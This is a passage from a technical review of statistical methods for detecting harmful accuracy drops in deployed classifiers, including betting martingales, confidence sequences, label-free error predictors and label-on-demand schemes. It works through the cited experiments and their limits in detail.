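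Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm is the strictest of the three guarantees, but it often slows detection, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) suggest controlling the average run length instead when a late alarm does much more harm than a false one. That suits an operator who can investigate an alarm with little effort and then resume monitoring. If every alarm takes the classifier out of service, the stricter guarantee may be worth the delay.

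### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

One way to allow unlimited checks is to measure evidence as the winnings of an imaginary bettor. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the classifier's error rate is above a limit $c$. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if labeled prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. After $t$ predictions, the bettor's wealth is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(Z_i-c)\bigr).$$

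The stake $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and $1/c$, and the bettor must choose it before learning whether prediction $i$ is right. With a limit of 20% and a stake of 1, each error multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is

$$0.2\times1.8+0.8\times0.8=1.$$

No choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average in that case, and if the error rate is lower, the bettor loses money on average. This wealth is an example of a test martingale, which starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no tendency to grow while the null hypothesis is true. (When the average can also fall, the strict term is test supermartingale.) Ville's inequality limits how often it can become large:

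$$P(M_t\ge 1/\delta\ \text{for some } t)\le\delta.$$

An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. To see why, suppose many bettors play this game and each stops at 100. If more than 1% of them reached 100, their average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible at these odds.

If the error rate rises to 40%, the wealth in the example takes about 45 labeled predictions to reach 100. If the error rate rises only to 25%, a stake of 1 is too large, and the wealth usually shrinks. The best stake is then about 0.31, and reaching 100 takes about 620 predictions. The operator can get alarms sooner by accepting a higher chance of false ones. Raising the alarm at a wealth of 5 takes about a third as long as waiting for 100, but allows up to a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

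Nobody knows the new error rate in advance, so the bettor has to learn the stake from earlier predictions. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\hat\mu_{t-1}-c}{\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2+(\hat\mu_{t-1}-c)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu_{t-1}$ and $\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2$ are the mean and variance of the earlier errors. They set the stake to zero if the formula gives a negative number, and cap it at $1/(2c)$.

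The choice of null hypothesis matters as much here as it does for a single batch. Conformal test martingales test whether all the data come from one distribution, so they respond to any change, harmful or benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried them on two slow changes in the class mix, one benign and one harmful, and the martingale's wealth behaved similarly in both. When a harmful shift was already present at the first input, the wealth did not grow, because the production data all came from the same shifted distribution. Related martingales can help to distinguish causes after an alarm.

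### Confidence sequences

Betting also gives a lower bound on the error rate. Imagine a separate bettor for every possible limit $c$. Once a bettor's wealth reaches $1/\delta$, the operator rules out error rates at or below that bettor's limit. The lowest rate that remains is the lower bound $L_t$, and it rises as evidence accumulates. If $R_T$ is the true production error rate, then

$$P(R_T\ge L_t\ \text{for all } t)\ge 1-\delta.$$

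Bounds with this property form a confidence sequence. An ordinary confidence interval offers the same protection only at one sample size that the operator fixes in advance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated events that each had a 60% chance of occurring, then calculated ordinary and betting-based lower bounds on that probability. Both kinds were meant to be wrong at most 10% of the time, and both met that limit when checked once. When the bounds were checked repeatedly as the sample grew to 1,000, the chance that an ordinary bound had been wrong at some point soon exceeded 10%, while the betting-based bounds stayed within the limit.

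### Comparing production errors with the reference set

Their monitor combines a confidence sequence for production with an ordinary upper bound for the reference set, whose size does not change. Let $U_S$ be the upper bound on the reference error rate $R_S$, and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U_S+\varepsilon.$$

If the shift is benign and both bounds are correct, no alarm is possible, because

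$$L_t\le R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon\le U_S+\varepsilon.$$

A false alarm therefore requires at least one wrong bound. If the upper bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the confidence sequence has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

In their simulations, 1,000 reference examples gave an upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error. If the measured error is 10% and the tolerance is five points, the lower bound in production, $L_t$, has to exceed 17.5% to trigger an alarm. If the true reference error is also 10%, a production error of 17% is harmful, but the monitor will probably never detect it, because $L_t$ is unlikely to rise above the true rate however many production labels arrive. A larger reference set narrows this gap. At a production error of 25%, an alarm takes about 170 labeled predictions with the best stake and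 a 5% limit for the production bound.

The guarantee holds for every kind of shift, including a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the monitor counts true errors. The guarantee requires labels, independent predictions, and a loss with known upper and lower limits, such as a simple count of errors. The labels can arrive late, but if they take 120 days, the monitor can't raise an alarm about a shift until at least 120 days after it happens.

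In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points. The only distortion that consistently raised an alarm was translation, which moves the digit within the image and would probably trouble people the least.

### A running average hides a late drop

When the error rate changes over time, the monitor tracks the running risk, which is the average expected error rate since monitoring began:

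$$\bar R_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}R_i.$$

The expected error rate at step $i$ is $R_i$. An alarm counts as correct only if the running average of $R_i$ has exceeded the reference error by more than the tolerance. A long period of low error therefore delays the detection of a later drop in accuracy.

Suppose the error rate is 10% for 900 predictions and then jumps to 30%, with a tolerance of five points. The running risk takes another 300 predictions to pass 15%. In general, if the error rises by $\Delta$ after $t_0$ good predictions, the running risk passes the limit after

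$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta-\varepsilon}\,t_0$$

more predictions. Even with perfect knowledge of every error rate, a monitor of this kind would need four months to detect a 20-point drop that follows a good year. Sampling uncertainty adds further delay.

Timans and colleagues test the current error rate instead, again with true labels. They compared their betting method with a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever the observed running average passes the limit. On a task of recognizing unfamiliar images, the simple rule raised many false alarms, while the betting method stayed within its false-alarm guarantee but had longer delays. On satellite images from later years, the betting method had the shortest delays of the methods with such a guarantee.

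Late shifts slow their method too, because its stake stays at zero until the mean of the earlier errors exceeds the limit. If the limit is 20% and the error rate rises from 10% to 40% after 1,000 predictions, the method would typically not start betting for another 500 predictions. Using only a recent window of predictions shortens the wait, but Timans and colleagues warn that it can increase false alarms.

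Another solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. A test that starts near the time of the drop includes few of the better predictions made before it. Each new test adds a chance of a false alarm, so the operator can no longer limit the probability of ever raising one. But if each test has level $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps. *E-detectors* (2022) gives the same guarantee for a single measure of evidence that covers all possible starting times. To average at least 1,000 days before a false alarm, an operator who monitors daily would set the threshold for this measure at 1,000.

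### Replacing true errors with predicted ones

Where labels are unavailable, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the true errors with predictions. Their method, from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, has four steps:

1. Train an error predictor, a second model that estimates from an input how large the classifier's error will be.
2. On separate labeled data, choose a cutoff that divides true errors into high and low, and a threshold for the predicted error. The method considers only pairs for which at most a set share of the inputs above the threshold, such as 20%, have low true errors. From these, it picks the pair that finds the most high-error inputs.
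3. In production, flag every input whose predicted error is above the threshold.
4. Use the share of flagged inputs to calculate a lower bound on the share with high errors, and raise an alarm when this bound exceeds the reference level by more than the tolerance.

Averaging the predicted errors would be simpler, but it requires the predictor to estimate the size of each error accurately, while flagging only requires it to score most high-error inputs above most low-error ones.

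To test how accurate the predictor has to be, the researchers used four tabular datasets about house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed most training records from one part of the population, such as those above the median of some variable, and gradually brought such records back in production. The predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in error size (an R-squared below 0.3). Even so, they flagged 40% to 90% of high-error inputs in production. Usually less than 25% of the flagged inputs had low errors, though the figure sometimes reached 40%.

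These conditions probably favored the method. The researchers describe removing the records only from the main model's training data, so the error predictor could apparently still learn that the main model did badly on them. An entirely new kind of input would be a harder test.

### What its false-alarm control assumes

The share of production inputs with high errors is at least the flagged share minus the share that are flagged but have low errors. Amoukou and colleagues cannot measure that second share without labels, so they use its value on the reference set. Their guarantee therefore assumes that, on average since monitoring began, inputs that are flagged but have low errors are no more common in production than on the reference set:

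$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}P_i(\text{flagged, low error})\le P_S(\text{flagged, low error}).$$

The following example ignores sampling uncertainty. In both production cases, the monitor flags 35% of inputs.

| Share of all inputs | Reference set | More hard inputs | More inputs that only look hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, high error | 12% | 28% | 12% |
| Flagged, low error | 3% | 7% | 23% |
| Not flagged, high error | 8% | 6% | 8% |
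| All high errors | 20% | 34% | 20% |
| Lower bound from the method | 12% | 32% | 32% |

With a tolerance of five points, the method raises an alarm in both cases because 32% exceeds 25%. The alarm is correct if there are more hard inputs, but false if the extra flagged inputs only look hard. For example, a fraud classifier that used to do badly on foreign payments might start receiving many simple ones from tourists.

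The assumption also fails in the case with more hard inputs, since 7% is more than 3%. The predictor is as precise as before, with 20% of flagged inputs having low errors, but it flags more inputs. The lower bound is still valid because the 6% of inputs with errors that the predictor missed outweigh the extra mistaken flags. Schirmer and colleagues use a weaker assumption that accounts for the missed errors. It holds in this case but not when the extra inputs only look hard.

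Amoukou and colleagues checked their assumption against true labels and found that it held about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point. That matters little if the operator tolerates a rise of five points, but the operator cannot measure the excess without labels. Schirmer and colleagues found that the assumption failed for ordinary classification errors on increasingly noisy photographs, and that the lower bound eventually became invalid.

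Schirmer and colleagues use the classifier's own confidence to flag inputs instead of training an error predictor. They designed the method for classifiers that keep adapting to unlabeled data, and the assumption it relies on held in most of their tests. The only violation that lasted a whole test occurred when a classifier that did not adapt was given the noisiest photographs. This is a concern for ordinary deployments, where the classifier usually stays fixed. Checking the assumption also requires labels.

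Neither assumption ensures that the monitor detects a harmful shift, least of all a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### How well predicted errors work

Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with one that averages the predicted errors. They tested both on the artificial shifts described above and on census data, where they trained a classifier on one state's 2014 records and applied it to other states and years.

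| Data | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| Artificial shifts | Share above threshold | 83% | 11% |
| Census | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |
| Census | Share above threshold | 48% | 1.9% |

On the census data, the threshold method raised alarms an average of about 430 inputs after the shift, but it missed more than half of the harmful shifts. The tests used a tolerance of zero, so the missed shifts could have been very small.

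The comparison on artificial shifts is not fully direct because the two methods had different targets. The researchers counted a shift as harmful for a method if that method would have raised an alarm when given the true errors. By that standard, 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts were harmful for the threshold method and 1,218 for the average. These counts can differ because a larger share of high errors does not always mean a higher average error.

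The published results also come from a more sensitive version of the threshold method. It compares the lower bound with the share of reference inputs that are both flagged and high-error (12% in the example) instead of the share that are high-error (20%). Its guarantee covers only a rise in flagged high errors. The stricter version, which uses all high errors, had fewer false alarms but detected far fewer shifts, and none in the house-price data.

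On the health data, the researchers also compared their method with Detectron, which fine-tunes models to disagree with the classifier. Before any shift had begun, Detectron raised an alarm on about two-thirds of batches of 100 inputs, while the threshold method raised none. With 2,000 inputs, some of them shifted, Detectron detected 96% of harmful shifts and the threshold method detected 40%, but 61% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 2% of the threshold method's. Detectron's false-alarm rate before the shift was far above its usual 5% target, so its setup may have been poorly suited to these data. The threshold method raised few false alarms, but it still missed 26% of harmful shifts after nearly 8,600 inputs.

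### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2026, avoids assumptions about the quality of predicted errors by checking them against true labels. At each step, the operator has many unlabeled inputs and a few labeled ones. A second model, which can be a large language model, labels all of them. The monitor calculates the deployed classifier's error rate according to these model-made labels, and uses the true labels to correct it:

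$$\hat R_t=\eta_t\,a_t+\bigl(e_t-\eta_t\,b_t\bigr).$$

Here $a_t$ is the error rate on the unlabeled inputs according to the model-made labels, $b_t$ is the corresponding rate on the labeled inputs, and $e_t$ is the true error rate on those inputs. The weight $\eta_t$ controls how much the estimate relies on the model-made labels.

Suppose the model-made labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabeled inputs and 13% on the labeled ones, where the true rate is 20%. With a weight of 1, the estimate is

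$$12\%+(20\%-13\%)=19\%.$$

The estimate is correct on average, no matter how bad the second model is. If that model underestimates the error by seven points, it does so on both sets of inputs, and the correction adds the seven points back. The monitor averages these estimates over time, calculates a confidence sequence, and applies the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

A good labeling model reduces random variation in the estimate. With one labeled and 15 unlabeled inputs per step, a perfect labeling model would make the estimate as precise as one from 16 true labels. If the classifier errors found using the model's labels were unrelated to the true errors, the best weight for those labels would be zero, and the monitor would use only the true labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate the best weight from the previous 60 steps.

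Model-made labels do not always speed up detection, because they widen the range of possible estimates. The true error on one prediction lies between 0 and 1, but with a weight of 1 the corrected estimate can lie between −1 and 2. A confidence sequence has to allow for that wider range, so model-made labels speed up detection only if they reduce the variation in the estimates enough to compensate.

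### Delay and false alarms in the experiments

In the main experiments, each step had one labeled and 15 unlabeled inputs, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm was capped at 25%. One task was to classify photographs that became increasingly noisy. In the other, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200. The table gives approximate step numbers.

| Task | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with model-made and true labels | Alarm with true labels only |
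|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Question answering | 280 | 500 | 530 |

Model-made labels shortened the delay between the running risk passing the limit and the alarm by 20% for photographs and 12% for questions. At one true label per step, this saved 40 labels for photographs and 30 for questions. The label-free monitor from Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm on the photographs during the test.

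Better labeling models led to earlier alarms. For the questions, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labeling models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Adjusting the weight during monitoring instead of fixing it at 1 made the alarm come 11 to 21 steps earlier.

The deployed classifier can also provide the model-made labels itself. Those labels would always match its predictions, so counting errors would add no information. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a squared loss, which also depends on the classifier's confidence. With this loss, the alarm on the photographs came at step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

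They also ran the question-answering monitor repeatedly without a harmful shift. The share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target at every step, consistent with the guarantee. However, a limit of 15% or 25% is high for a monitor that interrupts a service, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee limits the chance of ever raising an alarm while the running risk remains within the tolerance. It requires:

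- a labeled reference set that represents the classifier's normal performance;
- at least one true label at every step;
- labeled and unlabeled inputs from the same current distribution, with all examples independent of one another;
- a loss with known upper and lower limits;
- a weight that depends only on data from earlier steps and stays below a fixed maximum.

It makes no assumption about the kind of shift or the accuracy of the labeling model. It can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the true labels reveal the shift even if the labeling model still follows the old rule.

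The hardest requirement to meet in practice is that labeled and unlabeled inputs come from the same distribution. A lender that has labels only for the loans it granted cannot use them to correct estimates for all applicants. It needs a random sample that includes applicants it would normally reject. Late labels cause a similar problem. If a payment company uses January labels to correct estimates for May, it assumes the labeling model makes the same mistakes in both months. Matching January's labels with January's unlabeled payments preserves the guarantee, but the alarm then applies only to accuracy in January.

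The monitor also requires a steady supply of labels, even when nothing is wrong. In the question-answering test, it used about 500 true labels before the alarm, 200 of them before the questions became harder. Collecting labels only after a label-free signal would avoid much of this labeling.

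## Confirming a suspected drop with a few labels

A label-free signal is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen, but it can be a good reason to collect labels. For example, a few hundred labels would distinguish the harmful shift to South Dakota from the benign one to Washington, DC, although the inputs shifted by similar amounts. The operator can therefore make the label-free monitor sensitive, collect labels after a signal, and raise an alarm only if the labels show a harmful drop. A false signal then leads to some extra labeling instead of a needless investigation.

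### How many labels confirmation takes

Suppose accuracy on the reference set is 90% and the operator wants to detect a fall to 85%. The operator labels $n$ random production inputs and raises an alarm if the measured accuracy is below a cutoff. The measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true accuracy.

If accuracy is still 90%, the chance of an alarm should be 5%, which puts the cutoff 1.645 standard deviations below 90%. If accuracy has fallen to 85%, the chance of an alarm should be 80%, which puts the cutoff 0.842 standard deviations above 85%. These two distances must add up to five points:

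$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{n}}+0.842\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{n}}=0.05,$$

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.300+0.842\times0.357}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 250.$$

The cutoff is then about 86.9%. The same calculation gives the price of other tests:

| Accuracy under the null hypothesis | Accuracy to detect | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 70 |
| 90% | 85% | 250 |
| 90% | 87% | 670 |
| 85% | 80% | 340 |

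The first three rows test for any drop below 90%. An operator who can tolerate a five-point drop needs the last row, because the labels must then show that accuracy is below 85%.

The calculation assumes a random sample. It is also safer to label inputs that arrive after the signal, because a batch can set off the monitor just by happening to contain many hard inputs. The classifier will do worse on that batch even if nothing has changed.

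### Two tests in sequence

Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018), in *Request-and-Reverify*, presented an early system of this kind. An unlabeled test runs continuously, and a labeled test runs only when the unlabeled test gives a signal. An alarm needs both. If $F$ means that the unlabeled test gives a signal and $V$ that the labeled test confirms it, then

$$P(\text{alarm})=P(F)\,P(V\mid F)\le P(F).$$

This inequality holds whether or not accuracy has fallen, so adding the labeled test can reduce both false alarms and detections but cannot increase either. In the illustration below, the labeled test has the 5% and 80% rates from the calculation above.

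| | No change | Benign shift | Harmful shift | Harmful shift, inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled test gives a signal | 20% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Labeled test then confirms it | 5% | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Alarm | 1% | 4.5% | 72% | 16% |

More labels could raise the labeled test's detection rate from 80% to nearly 100%. Overall detection would still be limited to 90% for the ordinary harmful shift and 20% for the one that leaves inputs unchanged, because the labeled test runs only after the unlabeled test signals. The unlabeled test should therefore be set to signal often.

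The labeled test has to be strict enough to limit false alarms on its own, because the unlabeled test gives a signal almost every time after a benign shift. At a significance level of 25%, the labeled test would need only about 100 labels, and the overall false-alarm rate on unchanged data would rise from 1% to 5%. After a benign shift, however, the overall rate would be about 23%.

### Request-and-Reverify in practice

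HHT-CU, one of two versions Yu and colleagues built, tracks the classifier's uncertainty, measured as the distance between its predicted probabilities and a fully confident prediction. With two classes, this is $\sqrt2$ times one minus the confidence. When average uncertainty rises by more than chance would explain, the system requests labels for $N$ inputs from before that point and $N$ from after it, where $N$ is the size of the original training set. It trains a new classifier on each half, tests it on the other half, and compares the errors with those from random splits of the same data. If the errors differ too much, the system confirms the change and updates the deployed classifier with the newer labels.

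HHT-AG compares each feature's distribution in an older window with its distribution in a newer one. If it detects a change, it repeats the comparison for each feature paired with the label.

Neither labeled test directly checks whether the classifier has become less accurate. HHT-AG can confirm a covariate shift that doesn't reduce accuracy, because a change in a feature also changes the joint distribution of that feature and the label. The examples labeled for HHT-CU include the inputs that caused the signal, so the two halves it compares may differ even without a real change, and its nominal 1% false-alarm rate is approximate.

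One test used USENET1, a stream of newsgroup messages that a user finds interesting or not, in which the user's interests change four times. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of changes detected. The methods DDM and HDDM monitor errors using every label.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Labels used | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHT-CU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 31% | 85% |
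| HHT-AG | none detected | 0 | 0% | 57% |
| DDM | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% | 83% |
| HDDM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 83% |
| Never updated | none detected | 0 | 0% | 57% |

HHT-CU matched the best fully labeled method with less than a third of the labels, though four changes is a small sample. On a dataset of typing patterns, its precision was again 1.00, but it detected only 14% of the changes. HDDM did no better, even though it used every label.

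The synthetic dataset 4CR demonstrates the limit shown in the last column of the illustration, because its labels change while the overall distribution of its inputs stays the same. Neither version gave a signal, so neither requested a label or detected any change. An operator who tracked only labeling costs would not have noticed this failure. DDM and HDDM detected nearly all of the changes.

Staging does not guarantee low costs either. On two other synthetic datasets, HHT-AG requested 97% and 98% of the labels.

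MLDemon (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) also combines signals from the inputs with labels requested on demand. According to Cao, the analysis of MLDemon covers the average cost of monitoring under gradual drift. Cao's own analysis (November 2026) covers the delay before an alarm and how much of that delay is unavoidable with a limited label budget.

### The wait for the next label

In Cao's model, the monitor sees every input, one at a time, and can request a label to learn whether the prediction was wrong. The label rate $b$ is the limit on the average share of inputs it can request labels for while the data still match the reference set. There is no limit after a change.

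Let $\tau$ be the highest acceptable error rate. The null hypothesis is that the error rate stays at or below $\tau$, even if the inputs change, so a change in the inputs alone can never justify an alarm. Evidence against this hypothesis comes from bets on the labeled predictions, as in the anytime-valid tests described earlier. An unlabeled input leaves the bettor's wealth unchanged. With an alarm threshold of $A$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ inputs is at most $m/A$.

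Even with every label, collecting enough evidence takes time. If the error rate rises to $r$, each label contributes on average at most

$$h(r)=r\log\frac r\tau+(1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{1-\tau},$$

so an alarm takes about $\log A/h(r)$ inputs. In the census example, $\tau$ is 20.1% and the error in South Dakota is 27.8%, which gives $h\approx0.017$. With $A$ set to one million, the formula predicts a delay of about 820 inputs. The average in Cao's experiments was 878.

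This is far more than a single check would need. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, about 180 labels would show that South Dakota's error exceeds the limit. The larger number is needed to keep false alarms at least a million inputs apart on average.

Cao proved that a rule which decides when to label using only past labels has a worst-case delay of at least about

$$\frac{\log A}{h(r)}+\frac1b.$$

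The bound leaves out smaller terms and applies when $b$ is small and $A$ is large. The worst case covers every possible starting time of the shift and everything that may have happened before it.

The extra $1/b$ comes from waiting for the first label after the error rises. If the monitor labels every hundredth input and the error rises just after a label, 99 inputs pass before the next one. A cleverer schedule cannot remove this wait. If a rule labels $N$ of $K$ inputs, the other $K-N$ inputs fall into at most $N+1$ gaps, so the average gap is close to $1/b$ inputs when $N$ is close to $bK$. If the rule ignores the inputs, the monitor gets no evidence of the change during a gap. It can start collecting evidence only when the gap ends, so the wait adds to the time needed to detect the change from labels. At a label rate of 0.2%, the wait is about 500 inputs.

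The result requires a limit on the chance of an early false alarm. Limiting the average time to a false alarm is not enough. For example, a monitor could, with probability $b$, label every input and use the threshold $A/b$, and otherwise raise an alarm on the first input. Its average label rate is $b$, and its average time to a false alarm is at least $A$. If it continues past the first input, it is labeling every input, so no gap between labels delays detection. But at a label rate of 1%, it raises a false alarm on the first input 99% of the time.

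### Letting the inputs start the labeling

A shift in the inputs can end the wait early. Cao's input-triggered rule divides the stream into blocks of $w$ inputs and calculates the average input $\bar X$ in each. If a block's average is too far from the reference average, which Cao sets to zero, the rule labels every input in the next block:

$$w\,\|\bar X\|^2\ge c_b.$$

The threshold $c_b$ makes this happen with probability $b$ on reference data.

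Cao analyzed this rule for inputs with a multivariate normal distribution whose mean shifts by a fixed distance when the error rises. The delay is $\log A/h(r)$ plus terms that grow only logarithmically in $1/b$ and in $\log A$. When $b$ is proportional to $1/\log A$, the rule saves at least $1/b$ inputs over any rule that uses only past labels, apart from a much smaller correction. The true saving may be larger, because no one knows whether a label-only rule can reach the lower bound on delay.

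The false-alarm guarantee holds when labels are chosen this way. The decision to label an input depends only on earlier data, so the rule cannot pick out the inputs the classifier seems most likely to get wrong. The analysis assumes labels arrive as soon as the monitor requests them, so late labels add to the delay.

The input trigger can't detect a rise in error that occurs without any change in the inputs. Cao proved that in this case the $1/b$ wait applies to every rule, including those that use the inputs. To cover this case, a hybrid rule splits the label budget between the input trigger and a second rule based on past labels.

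The label-based rule requires labels for a run of consecutive inputs and keeps a score that rises with each error and falls with each correct prediction. If the score drops below zero, labeling pauses for a fixed number of inputs and then restarts. When the error rate is high, the score can climb so far that labeling never stops. The hybrid labels an input whenever either rule selects it, and both rules contribute to the same alarm. Giving the label-based rule half the budget roughly doubles its waiting time.

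### Delays in the experiments

In synthetic data, the error rate rose from 7% to 14%, past the 10% limit. As the label rate fell from 1% to 0.2%, the delay of the input-triggered rule stayed between about 1,300 and 1,400 inputs, while the delay of the best of 12 label-only rules grew from 4,692 to 20,601.

The input trigger's advantage over label-only rules is much larger than the theorem guarantees. At a label rate of 0.2%, the unavoidable wait is about 500 inputs, but the best label-only rule took about 19,000 inputs longer than the input trigger. Most of this gap comes from the particular rules tested, and a better label-only rule might narrow it.

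The table gives average delays for the census income classifier over 500 runs at each label rate. Each run continued for up to 200,000 inputs after the change, and a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 200,000. In the runs with unchanged inputs, Cao marked correct predictions as wrong and wrong ones as correct for a random 15% of inputs, which raised the error from 17.1% to 27.0%.

| Change and labeling rule | 1% labels | 0.5% labels | 0.2% labels |
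|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, input trigger | 1,156 | 1,225 | 1,293 |
| South Dakota, best of three label-only rules | 3,972 | 7,010 | 16,255 |
| Unchanged inputs, input trigger | 136,060 | 171,413 | 193,622 |
| Unchanged inputs, label-only rule | 4,906 | 8,417 | 18,957 |
| Unchanged inputs, hybrid | 9,614 | 17,597 | 41,934 |

For South Dakota, the input trigger was 3 to 13 times as fast as the best label-only rule, even though Cao picked that rule after seeing the results. The ratios were similar for West Virginia and Montana. In a second census task, about travel time to work, the ratio reached 19 at the lowest label rate. The hybrid's delays were within 3% of the input trigger's on all these shifts.

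Labeling a constant random share of inputs was far slower. At a rate of 0.5%, the average delay for South Dakota was about 156,000 inputs, and 152 of the 500 runs ended without an alarm. An alarm needs about 880 labels, which take 176,000 inputs to collect at one label per 200 inputs. The other rules are faster because they label intensively once something looks suspicious.

When the inputs did not change, the input trigger mostly failed. At a label rate of 0.2%, it raised no alarm in 458 of 500 runs on the income data and in all 500 on the travel data. The hybrid raised no alarm in four runs on the income data and 49 on the travel data. On the income data, the hybrid's delays were 2.0 to 2.2 times those of the label-only rule, roughly as expected from its halved budget.

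Small rises in error are even harder to confirm. Cao raised the income error to 21.0%, just above the limit of 20.1%, with unchanged inputs and a label rate of 0.5%. In 472 of 500 runs, the original label-only rule raised no alarm within a million inputs, because the way it rounded its score made the score fall on average even though the error was too high. A corrected version raised an alarm in every run, after an average of about 104,000 inputs.

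### The cost of a benign shift

The nominal label rate is guaranteed only on reference data. After the benign shift to DC, the input trigger requested more than 99.7% of all labels. At a nominal rate of 0.5%, an operator would expect to buy 1,000 labels for 200,000 inputs but would have bought nearly all 200,000, even though the classifier had become more accurate. In the travel task, both the input trigger and the hybrid requested about 99.98% of labels after the benign shift to Alaska.

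The trigger keeps comparing new inputs with the old reference average, so it never turns off. Cao tried a variant that also tests the opposite hypothesis, that the error is at or above the limit. Once the test rejects that hypothesis, which takes at least 2,000 labels, the variant adopts the new inputs as its reference and returns to light labeling. In DC, it labeled about 2% of inputs overall and raised no alarms in 500 runs at each label rate.

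This variant has weaker guarantees. Evidence from a period of good accuracy stays in the test, so if the error rises before the reset, the variant may wrongly accept the new conditions as safe. Cao tested it only on the income data.

### Labels as permission to continue

The same labels can also determine how the system responds. Drift2Act, from Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues' *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), lets the classifier operate only while labels show that its error is acceptable. Like the suitability filter, it takes unacceptable performance as the null hypothesis, so a shortage of labels can stop the classifier from operating.

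At each step, Drift2Act labels a random sample of $n$ inputs from a window of 1,024 recent ones. It adds a margin for sampling error to the sample's error rate $\hat R_t$:

$$U_t=\hat R_t+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{\pi^2n^2}{6\,\delta_t}},\qquad \delta_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the upper limit $U_t$ is never below the window's true error rate. If $U_t$ is at most 20%, the system continues and may make corrections that take little effort, such as recalibrating the classifier. If $U_t$ is higher, the system hands cases to people and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier version. Signals from the inputs and from the classifier's confidence help determine whether the sample size is 8, 32 or 64 labels.

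This guarantee also accounts for how the system chooses inputs to label. The signals affect only how many inputs it labels, and it picks them at random. However, the guarantee applies to the average error in the window, which lags behind the current error. In the experiments, labels took 50 steps to arrive. If the error jumped from 10% to 30%, the window's average would take about 560 steps to pass 20%.

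Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on three image streams. On tissue images from a sequence of hospitals, its error never exceeded 20%. The error exceeded 20% at 7 steps for the same system without the upper limit, and at 46 steps for a monitor that only raised alarms. On drawings and photographs from several sources, the corresponding counts were 1, 11 and 63.

These results do not fit the published formula and settings. With $\delta=0.05$ and the largest sample, 64 labels, the margin is 31 points at the first step and grows at every later step. $U_t$ would therefore exceed 20% even if every sampled prediction were correct. To continue past the first step, the system would need about 180 labels if every sampled prediction were correct, or about 880 if the sample's error rate were 10%.

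With the published settings, Drift2Act would hand over cases at every step, but Lamaakal and colleagues report unnecessary interventions at only 10% of steps on the tissue images. The experiments must have used a different limit or different settings, so they are not evidence that the published limit works with so few labels.

### Labeling the most uncertain inputs

Random sampling uses many labels on easy inputs. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, IUPM, that instead labels the inputs contributing most to the uncertainty of a label-free accuracy estimate. IUPM is for gradual shifts.

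IUPM uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points to minimize the total distance between matched points. It matches each batch to the previous one and traces the matches back to the labeled reference set, which gives each new input a mixture of reference labels. If 80% of that mixture agrees with the classifier's prediction, IUPM estimates an 80% chance that the prediction is correct. It averages these chances over the batch to estimate accuracy.

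Koebler and colleagues prove a limit on its error:

$$|\text{true error rate}-\text{estimate}|\le\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ limits the distance between the inputs of batches $i-1$ and $i$, and $L_i$ limits how quickly the label probabilities can change with distance. The overall limit grows as the chain gets longer. The proof assumes that nearby inputs in successive batches have similar label probabilities, so an input that occurs in both batches must have the same label probabilities in each. This rules out a concept shift with unchanged inputs.

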